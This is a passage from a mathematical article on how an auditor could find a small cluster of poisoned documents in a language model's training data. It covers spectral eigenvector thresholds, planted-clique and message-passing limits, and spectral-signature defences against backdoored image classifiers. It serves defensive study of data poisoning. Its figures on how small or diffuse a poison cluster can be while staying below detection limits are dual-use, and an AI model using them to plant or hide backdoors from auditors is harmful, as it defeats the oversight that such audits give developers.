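| 62,500 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The cutoff is n = 62,500, where √n equals 250. In general, the cluster must have more than (s/ρ)√n members for an eigenvector to reveal it. If ρ equals s, it needs more than 100 members among 10,000 examples, or more than 1,000 among a million.

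By the earlier estimate, the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained would have seen about 155 million documents. A cluster with ρ = s would need about 12,450 members to show up in a search of all of them. At s = 0.02, a cluster of 250 would show up only if ρ reached 0.996, which is almost the maximum for a cosine similarity. An eigenvector of the whole dataset could then reveal the poison only if the poisoned documents had almost identical gradients. With a less noisy kernel, at s = 0.002, the required ρ falls to about 0.1.

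The auditor can also run the calculation backwards. If the leading eigenvalue μ lies above the noise edge, then

ρm = (μ + √(μ² − 4s²n))/2.

For μ = 5.8 and s√n = 2, this gives ρm = 5, which is correct. Using the eigenvalue itself as the estimate of ρm would overstate it by 16%, and near the limit the estimate approaches twice the true value.

The gap between the leading eigenvalue and the noise edge is s√n(λ − 1)²/λ, which is tiny when λ is slightly above 1. At n = 40,000, the leading eigenvalue is 8.2 and the noise edge is 8. This gap is easy to detect in the ideal model, because chance moves the largest noise eigenvalue by only a few thousandths, but nobody would notice it on a plot of real eigenvalues. The entries of the eigenvector are much clearer evidence of the cluster.

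If q is the squared overlap, the members' entries average √(q/m), and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about √((1 − q)/n). At n = 10,000 these are 0.058 and 0.004, so the members' average is 14.5 times the noise's standard deviation. At n = 40,000, where q is only 0.36, it is still 9.5 times as large. A small cluster can be detected with only a modest share of the eigenvector's squared length, because that share is concentrated in a few entries while the noise is spread over all n.

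The formulas describe the limit of very large n, and at any finite n the transition is gradual. *Eigenvector distribution of random matrices under critical finite-rank deformations* (Bao, Wang and Zhu, 2026) describes this transition for Gaussian noise. It occurs where λ is within a few multiples of n^(−1/3) of 1, and there the squared overlap is n^(−1/3) times a random factor. For n = 62,500, n^(−1/3) is 0.025, so the transition runs from roughly λ = 0.95 to 1.05. If the random factor were 1, the cluster's members would stand out by about 2.5 standard deviations even at λ = 1. This gradual change matters little for planning a search, since λ = 0.25 is far outside that range.

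### The same limit for vectors

Similarities computed from vectors aren't independent, so they need a separate derivation of the limit. In the vector model with d coordinates, cluster membership adds variance only along the line joining the two means, which has length Δ. A fraction m/n of the examples is centred on one end of this line and the rest on the other, so the added variance is (m/n)(1 − m/n)Δ².

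Relative to the noise, the variance along the line is 1 + (m/n)(1 − m/n)Δ²/σ². The result of Baik and colleagues, with n vectors of d coordinates, says that this must exceed 1 + √(d/n). The condition is therefore

(m/n)(1 − m/n)Δ²/σ² > √(d/n).

If the cluster is a small part of the data, 1 − m/n is nearly 1, and the condition becomes

m > (σ²/Δ²)√(nd).

The vector condition is the earlier limit, m > (s/ρ)√n, with ρ/s = Δ²/(σ²√d). This ratio holds because the inner product of two members' vectors exceeds that of unrelated vectors by Δ² on average, and the inner products of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of σ²√d. In the running example, d is 2,500 and Δ² is 50σ², so at n = 10,000 the smallest visible cluster has 5,000/50 = 100 members, as before.

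Papers on clustering often state the limit for a dataset divided into equal groups, which hides how it depends on the size of a single group. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) gives the BBP transition for K groups in p dimensions as Δ² ≍ √(pK²/n), where ≍ means "of the order of". Each group has m = n/K members, so replacing K with n/m and p with d gives the same rule in terms of group size, Δ² ≍ √(nd)/m, in units of the noise variance.

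The two models agree about the limit but disagree about what lies above it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived separate overlaps for the two things that an analysis of vectors produces. One is the eigenvector of K, which has an entry for each example. The other is the estimated direction of the cluster's displacement, which has an entry for each coordinate. In terms of λ, the squared overlaps are

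- for the examples, (1 − 1/λ²)/(1 + √(n/d)/λ)
- for the direction, (1 − 1/λ²)/(1 + √(d/n)/λ).

At n = 10,000, the factor 1 − m/n lowers λ from 2.5 to 2.44. The overlaps are 0.46 for the examples and 0.69 for the direction, compared with 0.84 under the planted-cluster model.

This is because an example's own noise doesn't average out. In the planted-cluster model, an example's similarities to the 250 members contain 250 independent errors, which largely cancel in the sum. When similarities are computed from vectors, an example whose noise happens to place it far along the cluster's direction resembles all 250 members at once. Even if the direction were known exactly, members would stand out by only Δ/σ, about 7.1 standard deviations. With the estimated direction, this drops to 7.1 × √0.69, or 5.9.

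That is still plenty. At n = 40,000, the members' entries are still 3.8 standard deviations above the background on average, even though the squared overlap for the examples is only 0.08. Taking every example more than three standard deviations above the background would return about 200 of the 250 members and about 54 others, which is enough to reveal the trigger.

The noise edge is also higher when the similarities are computed from vectors. For n = 10,000 it is (1 + √(n/d))² = 9, compared with 5 in the planted-cluster model with the ones on the diagonal included. The cluster's eigenvalue of 10.7 is above both, but an auditor who used 5 as the edge would mistake hundreds of noise eigenvalues for clusters.

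### Kernels that use distances

Many programs compute similarity as a function of distance, usually with a Gaussian kernel, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two vectors. Couillet and Benaych-Georges (2015), in *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data*, worked out how spectral clustering behaves with such kernels when the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. They studied groups whose vectors follow Gaussian distributions, and used a normalised version of K that divides each similarity by the square roots of the two examples' total similarities.

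In so many dimensions, all pairs of examples are almost the same distance apart, whether or not they share a group. Because deviations from this typical distance are small, only the kernel function's value, slope and curvature at that distance matter. Couillet and Benaych-Georges prove that the normalised matrix then behaves like random noise plus a few extra eigenvalues, as before. For two groups with different means and equal noise in every direction, the condition for an informative eigenvector is again (m/n)(1 − m/n)Δ²/σ² > √(d/n).

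This condition is the same for any smooth kernel function whose slope at the typical distance isn't zero, so an auditor gains nothing by replacing inner products with a Gaussian kernel. If the slope is zero, the matrix doesn't capture the difference between the groups' means, though it can still capture differences in how the groups spread around their means.

A badly chosen kernel can also produce eigenvalues outside the noise band that are unrelated to any group. In one simulation with three groups, 512 examples and 2,048 dimensions, only the second and fourth of the four leading eigenvectors tracked the groups. The first was nearly constant, as it always is for this normalised matrix, and the third was noise. An isolated eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence of a cluster until someone has inspected its eigenvector.

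Couillet and Benaych-Georges compared their predictions with 192 images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos. The images are clearly not Gaussian, but the eigenvectors had roughly the averages and spreads that the theory predicted for each digit. This is encouraging, though each digit made up a third of the data, so the comparison did not test small clusters. Their proof also assumes that every group keeps a fixed share of the examples as n grows. For plain inner products and Gaussian noise, the theorems of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi do not need this assumption, so the limit for small clusters is better supported in that case.

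### Finding the direction and naming the members

An eigenvector can closely match a cluster's direction and still be of little use for identifying its members. Suppose a dataset has a million examples with 100 coordinates each, and 25,000 of the examples belong to a cluster whose mean is one noise level from the background's (Δ = σ). The signal ratio is about 2.4, and the eigenvector's squared overlap with the cluster's true direction is 0.83. But the members' average score along the eigenvector is only 0.9 standard deviations above the background's. About one in seven of the 25,000 highest-scoring examples would be members, compared with one in 40 in the whole dataset.

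Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, studied data of this sort, in which the distance between groups stays comparable to the noise level as the dataset grows. The groups overlap so much that no method can assign every example correctly. More data improves the estimate of the direction but does not reduce the noise in each example.

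The most extreme examples are still worth reading. In the case above, about 40 of the 100 highest-scoring examples would belong to the cluster, which may be enough to recognise what they have in common. The auditor could then describe the behaviour but would still be unable to remove the examples that cause it.

An eigenvector can reveal a large, diffuse cluster without showing which examples belong to it, but this rarely happens with small clusters. A small cluster is detectable only if Δ²/σ² exceeds √(nd)/m, which for 250 members among 10,000 examples in 2,500 dimensions requires a separation of 4.5σ. A small cluster that passes this limit is usually distinct enough for the auditor to identify most of its members.

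### Why a random sample makes the search harder

Since a fixed cluster gets harder to find as n grows, an auditor may be tempted to search a random sample of the data. But the sample also leaves out members of the cluster. If it keeps a fraction f of the examples, it contains about fm members among fn examples, and the signal ratio becomes

ρfm/(s√(fn)) = √f · λ.

This is always smaller than λ. Random sampling therefore saves computing time and never makes a cluster easier to see.

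When the ratio λ is comfortably above 1, the saving from using only a sample of the data can be worthwhile. In the running example at n = 10,000, the auditor could keep half the data and still have a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio falls to 1 when the auditor keeps 16% of the data, which leaves about 40 members among 1,600 examples. At n = 1,000,000, the ratio is too low even with all the data. Splitting the data into 100 batches of 10,000 would leave an average of 2.5 members per batch and reduce the ratio to 0.025.

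A random sample from a very large dataset will usually contain none of the cluster's members. For example, a sample of 100,000 documents from 100 million contains an expected 0.25 of the 250 targets. 78% of such samples would contain no targets, and only about 3% would contain two or more. A sample with fewer than two members has no excess similarity for any method to detect.

*Two-way kernel matrix puncturing* (2021) analyses a different way to save effort, which keeps every example but sets random entries of the data and the kernel matrix to zero. If the auditor keeps a random fraction f of the similarities, the cluster's eigenvalue is multiplied by f and the width of the noise band by √f, so λ is again multiplied by √f. Dividing the data into 1/f separate batches requires the same number of similarities and gives the same λ in each batch. But the punctured matrix keeps all the cluster's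 members together, so one eigenvector can show the whole cluster. However, the theory assumes that √n/m becomes negligible as n grows, meaning that the cluster is much larger than √n. In the running example √n/m is 0.4, so the prediction is less certain.

A filter that favours members of the cluster is much more useful than a random sample. If it keeps a fraction g of the cluster and a fraction f of everything else, λ changes by a factor of about g/√f, so the filter helps whenever g is larger than √f. For the running example at a million examples, keeping 80% of the members and 4% of the rest would raise λ from 0.25 to 1. The auditor might filter by source, date or format if there were reason to think the poisoned documents had these in common.

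### What the formulas assume

The formula ρm/(s√n) > 1 assumes a single cluster and noise that is independent, equally variable for every pair, and free of extreme values. Similarities computed from vectors are not independent. The limit still holds for them, but the eigenvector overlaps less with the cluster. If the background varies much more in some directions than in others, the noise edge rises and the formula underestimates the smallest detectable cluster.

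Extreme values cause problems because a few very high similarities can outweigh thousands of modest ones. Six identical copies of one document have a similarity of 1 with each other and add an eigenvalue of 5 to the matrix, as much as all 250 members of the running example. A similar problem arises in a graph where each example keeps only a few unweighted links. Wu and Xu note that simple spectral methods fail on very sparse graphs because some nodes have unusually many links and can dominate the leading eigenvectors.

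Having more than one cluster is less of a problem if there are only a few. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi allow any fixed number of clusters, provided their lists are perpendicular, which is true of clusters that share no members. Each cluster has to pass the limit on its own, and each one that does gets its own eigenvalue. If two clusters have the same ρm, however, their eigenvalues coincide and each eigenvector may mix the two. A weak cluster may also appear only in the fifth or fiftieth eigenvector, behind stronger but less interesting clusters, so the auditor should look well beyond the first.

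The limit also comes from using the eigenvector rather than from the data. Banks, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, point out that the leading eigenvector makes use of the hidden signal's simple structure but not of how few of its entries are nonzero. Its threshold stays at λ = 1 whether the signal involves half of the examples or one in a thousand. A method that also used the small number of nonzero entries could in principle succeed below that threshold.

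## What any method could find, and at what computing cost

In the running example, with a million training examples, the leading eigenvector reveals the cluster only if it has more than 1,000 members. The similarities contain enough information to find a much smaller cluster.

### Searching every possible group

Suppose an auditor with unlimited computing power knew that the cluster had m members. They could add up the similarities within every group of m examples and pick the group with the highest total. In the planted-cluster model, this is the group most likely to be the cluster, given the data, so no other method has a better chance of identifying exactly the right members.

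A group of m examples has about m²/2 pairs. The true cluster's total is therefore about ρm²/2, while the total for a group of unrelated examples averages zero, with a standard deviation of sm/√2. A single unrelated group would almost never win, but there are roughly (n/m)^m of them. The highest of N draws from a bell curve usually lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average (log is the natural logarithm), so the best chance group reaches about (sm/√2)·√(2m log(n/m)). The true cluster beats it if

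m > 4(s/ρ)² log(n/m).

With ρ = s, the cluster needs about 24 members among 10,000 examples and 40 among a million. A more careful count of the possible groups raises the 40 to 44. This requirement grows much more slowly with n than the eigenvector method's, which grows with √n.

This is an estimate rather than a proof. Wu and Xu apply the same argument to data split into two equal groups, where it gives a required signal 1.67 times as strong as the true limit because it ignores the overlap between competing splits. Two random groups of 40 among a million rarely share a member, so the error should be smaller here. For similarities computed from vectors, however, the estimate is too optimistic, because the noise in a group of vectors can line up by chance and make high totals more common than a bell curve predicts. Repeating the count for vectors with 2,500 coordinates gives about 85 members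 instead of 44.

Either way, 250 members are enough to identify the cluster in principle. But the number of possible groups of 250 in a million examples has 1,008 digits. Looking for just 45 of the members first would still mean checking about 10^214 groups.

### Planted cliques

Computer scientists have studied this gap most closely in the planted clique problem. Take n people and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. Then choose k people at random and make them all friends with one another, forming a clique. The task is to find those k people from the list of friendships.

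If +1 stands for a friendship and −1 for its absence, unrelated pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair inside the clique has the value 1. This is the planted-cluster model with ρ = s, but without noise inside the clique. The signal ratio is k/√n.

Coin flips alone produce cliques of about 2 log₂ n people, or 40 for a million people. Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that exhaustive search can find any planted clique larger than that. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works unless the planted clique's size, k, is at least some constant times √n. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n. For a million people, as in the running example, the gap therefore runs from about 40 to somewhere near 1,000.

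Kučera published the earliest method in 1995. It picks the people with the most friends and needs a clique somewhat larger than √n. In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used an eigenvector instead and proved that their method works for cliques of at least 10√n people. Later results on random matrices showed that the largest eigenvalue reveals whether a clique is present once the clique's size reaches about √n.

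The problem is harder still for arbitrary friendship networks. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group. A fast method for every network would settle the open P versus NP problem. This difficulty doesn't establish that planted cliques are hard to find, because a method could succeed on nearly all random networks and still fail on specially constructed ones.

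### Message passing

The eigenvector's limit comes partly from how the examples are weighted. Programs usually compute an eigenvector by giving every example a score and repeatedly multiplying the list of scores by K. An example with a score of −3 has as much influence as one with a score of +3, although it is much less likely to belong to the cluster.

Message passing gives more weight to likely members. Suppose that at some stage the background scores follow a standard bell curve and the members' scores are higher by μ on average. If an example with score x gets the weight f(x), the members' new scores will be higher by

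μ′ = λ · E[f(μ + z)] / √E[f(z)²],

where z is standard normal noise and λ is the signal ratio. With f(x) = x, as in the eigenvector computation, this gives μ′ = λμ, so the members pull away only if λ exceeds 1. The best choice is f(x) = exp(μx), which is proportional to the odds that the example is a member. It gives

μ′² = λ² exp(μ²).

With equal starting weights, the first round gives μ = λ. The members' lead, μ, then keeps growing if λ² exp(μ²) > μ² for every μ, which requires λ > 1/√e, or about 0.61. At λ = 0.7, the lead over seven rounds is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 5.2 standard deviations. At λ = 0.25, it stops growing at 0.26.

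The calculation assumes that the noise in each round is independent of earlier rounds. To make this nearly true, message passing subtracts the part of each example's score that comes from what the example itself sent out in the previous round. Kunisky and Mao credit Deshpande and Montanari with proving in 2015 that such a method finds planted cliques of size √(n/e) in only slightly more time than it takes to read the data.

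With ρ = s, the smallest clusters that each approach can find in the planted-cluster model are:

| n | Exhaustive search | Message passing | Leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 | 61 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 607 | 1,000 |
| 155,000,000 | 59 | 7,550 | 12,450 |

An auditor may not get this improvement in practice. The first round relies on cluster members having slightly higher total similarity than other examples. If the auditor centres the vectors before computing K, every row of K sums to zero, so the totals no longer differ. The formula becomes μ′² = λ²(exp(μ²) − 1), and a small initial difference grows only if λ exceeds 1, the same condition as for the eigenvector. Without centring, documents that resemble everything else would have the highest totals.

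### Paying for smaller clusters

Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) was a fundamental limit or only the limit of their algorithm. Kunisky and Mao show that slower methods can find smaller cliques. They choose a small pattern of links, such as a tree, and consider every way of placing it on the network. For each placement they multiply the +1s and −1s along its links, then add up the products. Products inside the clique are always +1, and the others tend to cancel in the sum.

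Using more patterns strengthens the signal. The number of trees on v labelled nodes grows roughly like e^v · v!, and counting all of them gives the same limit as message passing, √(n/e). Allowing some loops in the patterns lowers the limit to 0.332√n. The running time is then that of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, about n^2.37 using Kunisky and Mao's figure. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of proofs that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, includes a method that multiplies matrices in about n^2.25 steps, which would speed this up.

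A clique of 250 among a million people has a ratio of 0.25, which requires a further technique called boosting. Boosting means guessing that a person is in the clique, searching only among that person's friends, and repeating this for many people. A correct guess keeps the whole clique but only half of everyone else, so the ratio rises by a factor of √2. Kunisky and Mao combine boosting with tree counts to reach ratios down to 0.2145 in about n^2.79 steps. For a million people, that is roughly 60,000 times n², the number of entries in the table.

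These running times leave out constants and slowly growing factors, which may be enormous. The proof for the pattern counts also limits the patterns to log n/(5 log log n) nodes. At n = 1,000,000 this is about one node, and a pattern with one node has no links. The results therefore show how running time grows as n tends to infinity, but they don't provide a usable program for a million examples.

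Boosting is practical when the auditor already knows some of the members. Suppose the auditor has ten of the 250 poisoned documents, and ρ = s. The average similarity to those ten has noise of only s/√10, so the other members average about 3.2 standard deviations above the background. Keeping every example more than 2.5 standard deviations above the background average would retain about 179 of the 240 unknown members and 6,200 of the million others. This raises the signal ratio from 0.25 to 2.2, and the eigenvector can then separate the members from the other retained examples. Without the ten documents, the auditor would have to guess them, and each random guess has a one in 4,000 chance of being right.

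### Evidence that the gap is real

The standard conjecture is that no polynomial-time method can detect a planted clique of n^(1/2−ε) people, for any fixed ε above zero. Nobody has proved this, but the evidence for it is that every family of methods researchers have analysed fails on cliques that small.

One such family is the low-degree polynomials. A polynomial in the entries of K adds up products of similarities, and its degree is the largest number of similarities in any product. An example's total similarity to all others has degree 1, and a count of triangles has degree 3. Repeated multiplication by K, which produces the leading eigenvector, corresponds to a polynomial of degree around log n. Researchers can therefore analyse many algorithms at once by working out how well the best polynomial of a given degree can predict whether two examples belong to the same cluster.

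*Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers interpret the answer. If the best prediction is worthless even at degrees somewhat above log n, they take this as a sign that any algorithm needs more than polynomial time. If it is worthless up to degree n^c, for some constant c > 0, they expect a running time of around exp(n^c). These rules are conjectures. Researchers trust them because they have matched the best known algorithms for many statistical problems, although Chin and colleagues note that they fail for some kinds of problem.

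Other evidence concerns different restricted families of algorithms, including random local search and methods that use the data only through averages. Kunisky and Mao point out that the results for one powerful family, sum-of-squares relaxations, are slightly weaker because they don't cover every clique size below √n. Reductions extend the conjecture to other problems. As Wu and Xu describe, a reduction is a fast procedure that turns a network with a planted clique into data almost exactly like the data for another problem, such as finding a block of raised values in a noisy table. A fast method for the second problem would then also find cliques, so if planted clique is hard, the second problem is too.

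Widely trusted hardness assumptions can be false. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the worst-case time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true. A simpler refutation followed within a month, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). The practical effect may be small. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he expects no version of the new algorithm ever to beat the programs people already use for such formulas. The planted clique conjecture has not been refuted so far. The index of OpenAI's results lists no refutation, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses the conjecture as a basis for public-key encryption.

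Even if the conjecture is true, it does not determine whether a particular search is feasible, because its distinction between easy and hard sizes only has meaning as n grows. When n is a million, a cluster of 250 has about n^0.4 members, which the conjecture classes as hard, but that is also 0.25√n, which Kunisky and Mao's methods can handle in polynomial time. For a fixed dataset, feasibility depends on how much computing the search takes, and no known method makes that amount practical for 250 members at ρ = s. The evidence also covers only clusters hidden in pure noise and found from the similarities alone, so it does not rule out a keyword search, a filter by source or a kernel with a higher ρ/s.

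### When single pairs stand out

If the members of a cluster are similar enough, the auditor can simply look for the closest pairs. There are about n²/2 pairs of unrelated examples, and the highest of that many draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log(n²/2)) standard deviations above the average, or roughly 2√(log n). An average pair of members therefore beats every chance pair if

ρ/s > 2√(log n).

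This is about 6.1 for 10,000 examples, 7.4 for a million and 8.7 for 155 million. The formula does not depend on the cluster's size, so two members are enough.

The eigenvector requires ρ/s > √n/m. The two requirements are equal when

m = √n/(2√(log n)).

Below a certain cluster size, a search for close pairs succeeds at a lower ρ/s than the eigenvector does. That size is about 16 members among 10,000 examples, 135 among a million, and 1,400 among the 155 million documents in the estimate for the largest poisoned model. At s = 0.02, a cluster of 250 in that corpus needs ρ = 0.996 to appear in an eigenvector, but only 0.17 to appear in a list of the closest pairs.

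Pair search can do better than the crossover formula suggests, because the formula requires an average pair of members to stand out. A cluster of 250 has 31,125 pairs, and a few of them will be unusually similar by chance. Among 155 million documents, only about one unrelated pair would have a similarity above 8.2 standard deviations. If ρ were 5s, about 19 pairs of members would also exceed that threshold. An auditor who read the 20 closest pairs would see the trigger in nearly all of them.

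This relies heavily on the assumption that the similarity of unrelated pairs follows a bell curve. The corpus has 1.2 × 10^16 pairs, so if even one unrelated pair in a trillion were a near-copy, there would be 12,000 of them, enough to obscure the 19. Removing duplicate documents and boilerplate first is therefore essential.

An auditor with enough computing power to calculate the gradients can also compare every pair of them, despite the large number of pairs. With each gradient compressed to 25,000 numbers, the comparisons would take about 6 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Calculating the gradients for a 13-billion-parameter model and 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22, over thirty times as many, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

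Combining the two approaches can help when the signal is moderately strong. Suppose the 250 members among a million examples had ρ = 2s, which gives a signal ratio of 0.5. If the auditor keeps only the highest 0.05% of similarities as links of equal weight, members are about 200 times as likely to be linked to each other as unrelated examples. This raises the signal ratio to about 1.1, just high enough for an eigenvector to reveal the cluster. At ρ = s, the same step would lower the ratio from 0.25 to 0.12.

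### The Kesten–Stigum threshold

Real training data contain many groups, and researchers have studied the case of many groups mostly in graphs. In a stochastic block model with several communities of m nodes each, let t be the average number of links per node, and x the number of those links that a node has because of its community, beyond what the background rate would produce. The Kesten–Stigum threshold, named after two mathematicians who studied branching processes, is

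x = √t.

A node with 25 links on average would need more than five extra links within its community. For sparse graphs, x/√t is another form of the signal ratio, because x is the excess chance of a link times m, and √t corresponds to s√n.

In 2011 Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová used arguments from statistical physics to conjecture that fast methods can recover communities better than chance above this threshold but not below it. Mathematicians have since proved that, for two communities, no method succeeds below the threshold. With five or more communities, exhaustive search can succeed somewhat below it, but researchers believe that fast methods cannot.

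Those results assume that the number of communities stays fixed as the graph grows. Chin and colleagues let it grow too. They prove that fast recovery remains possible above the threshold, and that low-degree polynomials fail below it as long as the number of communities stays well under √n. For well over √n communities, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds below the threshold in sparse graphs, where the average number of links per node stays fixed as n grows.

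The algorithm counts chains of links that never step straight back. A rough calculation shows why √n matters. Two unrelated nodes have about t^ℓ/n chains of length ℓ between them, and belonging to the same community adds about x^ℓ/m. Dividing this addition by the noise in the chance count, √(t^ℓ/n), gives

(√n/m) · (x/√t)^ℓ.

Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, x/√t is greater than 1, so long enough chains always reveal the community. Below it, each extra step weakens the signal, but short chains can still work if there are more than √n communities, because each then has fewer than √n members and √n/m is greater than 1. The chains need to be just long enough to connect most members. If the communities have m = n^β members, the new threshold is about x = t^β, which is lower than √t when β is below one half. For communities of 100 nodes among a million, β is one third, so a node with 25 links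 needs about three extra links instead of five.

The theorem itself requires a stronger signal than this sketch does, with a factor of (log t)² and an unspecified constant. If the constant were 1, the guarantee for β = 1/3 would fall below the Kesten–Stigum threshold only when nodes had more than 200 billion links each. The theorem shows that the threshold is not a universal barrier, but it gives no usable figure for a graph of realistic size.

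Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, extend these results to denser graphs. They prove that low-degree polynomials fail below the new threshold at every density, up to logarithmic factors. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that succeed above it in moderately sparse graphs, where the chance of a background link shrinks like n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The best pattern to count depends on the density. Chains of about log n links are best only in the sparsest graphs, but shorter chains do as well at certain higher densities. When the chance of a background link is around 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million nodes, both two-step chains and triangles work. In still denser graphs, larger cliques or more elaborate patterns are better.

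With 10,000 communities of 100 nodes each and a background link probability of 0.001, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is a link probability of about 0.32 between members of the same community. The new threshold is about 0.10, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that level, two members share on average one neighbour from their own community, plus the one expected by chance.

Triangles can also reveal a single cluster. Suppose 100 members are hidden among a million examples with ρ = 2.25s. The auditor links every pair more than 3.09 standard deviations above the background average, which gives each example about 1,000 chance links. Members are linked to each other with a probability of 0.2, and the graph's signal ratio is 0.63, too low for the eigenvector to reveal the cluster. But about a dozen linked pairs of members would share at least 11 neighbours, compared with about five of the 500 million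 unrelated linked pairs. The dozen pairs would all come from the same 100 examples, while the five would be scattered across the million. With similarities computed from vectors, chance triangles are more common, so the cutoff of 11 shared neighbours would have to be higher.

Carpentier and colleagues report a related result for vectors drawn from bell curves. When there are at least √n clusters, a simple hierarchical clustering algorithm, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, succeeds below the Kesten–Stigum threshold for that model and is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They note that counting triangles or two-step chains is closely related to this algorithm.

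None of these methods can find the cluster in the running example when the dataset has a million examples. With ρ = s and 250 members, the number of neighbours that two members share exceeds its chance level by at most about 0.4 standard deviations, whatever the cutoff.

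## Separating a small cluster from a structured background

The limits calculated so far assume that noise is equally strong in every direction. Real documents differ in language, length, topic and format, and the leading eigenvector can reflect any of these differences instead of the cluster.

In the running example at n = 10,000, the cluster's mean lies about 7.1σ from the background's. This adds 1.2σ² to the variance along the line between them, for a total of 2.2σ². If the data also contain 1,000 documents of computer code, equally far from the rest, the code adds 4.5σ² along its own line and produces the leading eigenvector. It adds more variance than the cluster because it makes up a larger share of the data. Several dozen such groups would push the cluster's eigenvector far down the list. If the background's variances fall off gradually instead, the cluster may have no eigenvector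 of its own, because its direction blends with background directions of similar variance.

Backdoored image classifiers are good for studying this problem because the experimenters know which images they poisoned, so they can count how many a method finds.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In a typical attack, they took 250 or 500 pictures of aeroplanes, added a coloured pixel or a small shape to each, and labelled them as birds. A network trained on the altered data classified ordinary images correctly but tended to classify marked aeroplanes as birds.

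Their defence starts by training a network on the suspect data. For every image with a given label, the defender records the activation vector r from a late layer and subtracts the average r̄ for that label. The defender then finds the unit vector v along which these centred vectors vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Each image gets the score

τ = ((r − r̄)·v)².

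The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. The defender removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images they expect.

Two features of this setting make the search easier. First, the labels split the 50,000 images into ten classes that can be searched separately, so 250 poisoned images make up almost 5% of the class that contains them. Second, the mark predicts the label so well that the network learns to represent it strongly during training. When Tran and colleagues applied the same method to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

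### A guarantee that requires a constant share

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisoned images are far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, and let δ be the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, with length Δ. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The sufficient condition is

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The first step of the proof shows that v must point roughly along δ. The variance of the whole class along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·δ)², where the second term comes from the gap between the two means. Along δ itself, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)Δ². Since v is the direction of greatest variance,

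σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)Δ².

If the condition holds and ε is below one half, this rearranges to (v·δ)² ≥ ⅔Δ².

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most a fraction 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. Setting k = 1/√ε makes this fraction equal to ε. So if the two means are far enough apart along v, a cutoff between them misclassifies only a small fraction of each group.

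For 250 poisoned images among 5,250, ε is 0.048 and the condition requires a separation of about 11.2σ. The means are then at least 10.2σ apart along v. Some cutoff will catch at least 238 of the 250 poisoned images and wrongly flag at most 238 of the 5,000 clean ones. If the data were bell-shaped, the cutoff would flag hardly any clean images. The bound is looser because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape.

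*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of coordinates in these activation vectors as 4,096. If the variance is equal in every direction, the eigenvector limit for 250 poisoned images among 5,250 is then about 4.4σ. At 4.4σ, however, the eigenvector only begins to lean towards the poisoned images, whereas 11.2σ guarantees that most of them can be separated. In the guarantee, σ is also defined differently, as the spread in the background's most variable direction, which in real data may be many times the typical spread.

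The two conditions depend on n in different ways. In terms of the number of poisoned examples, they are

- m ≥ 6(σ²/Δ²)n for the guarantee
- m > (σ²/Δ²)√(nd) for the equal-variance limit.

In the running example, Δ² is 50σ², so the guarantee requires the cluster to contain 12% of the data. That is 1,200 examples out of 10,000, or 120,000 out of a million. The equal-variance limits for those dataset sizes are 100 and 1,000 examples, respectively.

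The guarantee requires a constant fraction because it rests on weak assumptions about the background. If ordinary images may have a variance of σ² along some unknown direction, the cluster has to add more than σ² to guarantee that it determines the leading eigenvector. Collecting more data measures the ordinary variance more accurately but doesn't reduce it. If the background is known to have the same variance in every direction, any excess suggests a cluster, so the variance the cluster adds only has to exceed the measurement error, which is about √(d/n) and shrinks as n grows.

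Tran and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets, with a 10 instead of the 6. It requires on the order of d log n/ε images. For this network, that is more than a million images in a single class, even if the unstated constant is only 1. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work but does not cover a class of 5,250 images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues report results for 18 combinations of classes and marks on their main network, each tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 250, the method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 18 cases and all but one in another four. In the remaining five, it missed 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57. With 500, it removed every poisoned image in 11 cases and never missed more than seven.

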